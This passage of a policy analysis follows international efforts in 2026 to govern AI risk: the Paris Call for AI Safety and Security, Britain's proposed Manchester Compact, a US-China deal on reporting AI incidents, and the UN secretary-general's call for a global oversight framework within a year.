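None of these comes close to a third of states, the point at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm cascade, and the two critical states joined neither of the 2026 texts. Fewer governments joined than in 2023, even though the incidents had since made the danger more concrete. The most likely reason is that supporting the Call for Control means agreeing to more. At Bletchley governments agreed that models could do catastrophic harm, which did not commit them to inspections. In the autumn they were asked to support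 compulsory tests and a possible new institution. Diplomats working on autonomous weapons had met the same difficulty.

France and Britain soon backed texts of their own. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google and Meta did not sign. In Britain the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. He means to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It helps that both critical states belong to the G20,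 but the United States spent September urging the other members to leave AI alone.

The centre's review also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which received much less attention than the calls and declarations. If the two governments keep to it, it may do more to establish a norm than twenty signatures from countries without frontier developers, because each would come to expect the other to report when something goes wrong. But the deal only commits them to exchange information about accidents, which falls far short of an agreement not to build something.

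António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats before the Assembly opened. On 23 November he asked governments to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had earlier set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the conference on those weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue talks until 2028.

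The Global Call for AI Red Lines had also set the end of 2026 as the deadline for governments to agree on what AI must never do. By 5 December they had not reached an agreement. Guterres's appeal in effect moves that deadline to November 2027, six months after the UN's Dialogue on AI is due to meet for the last time under its present mandate.
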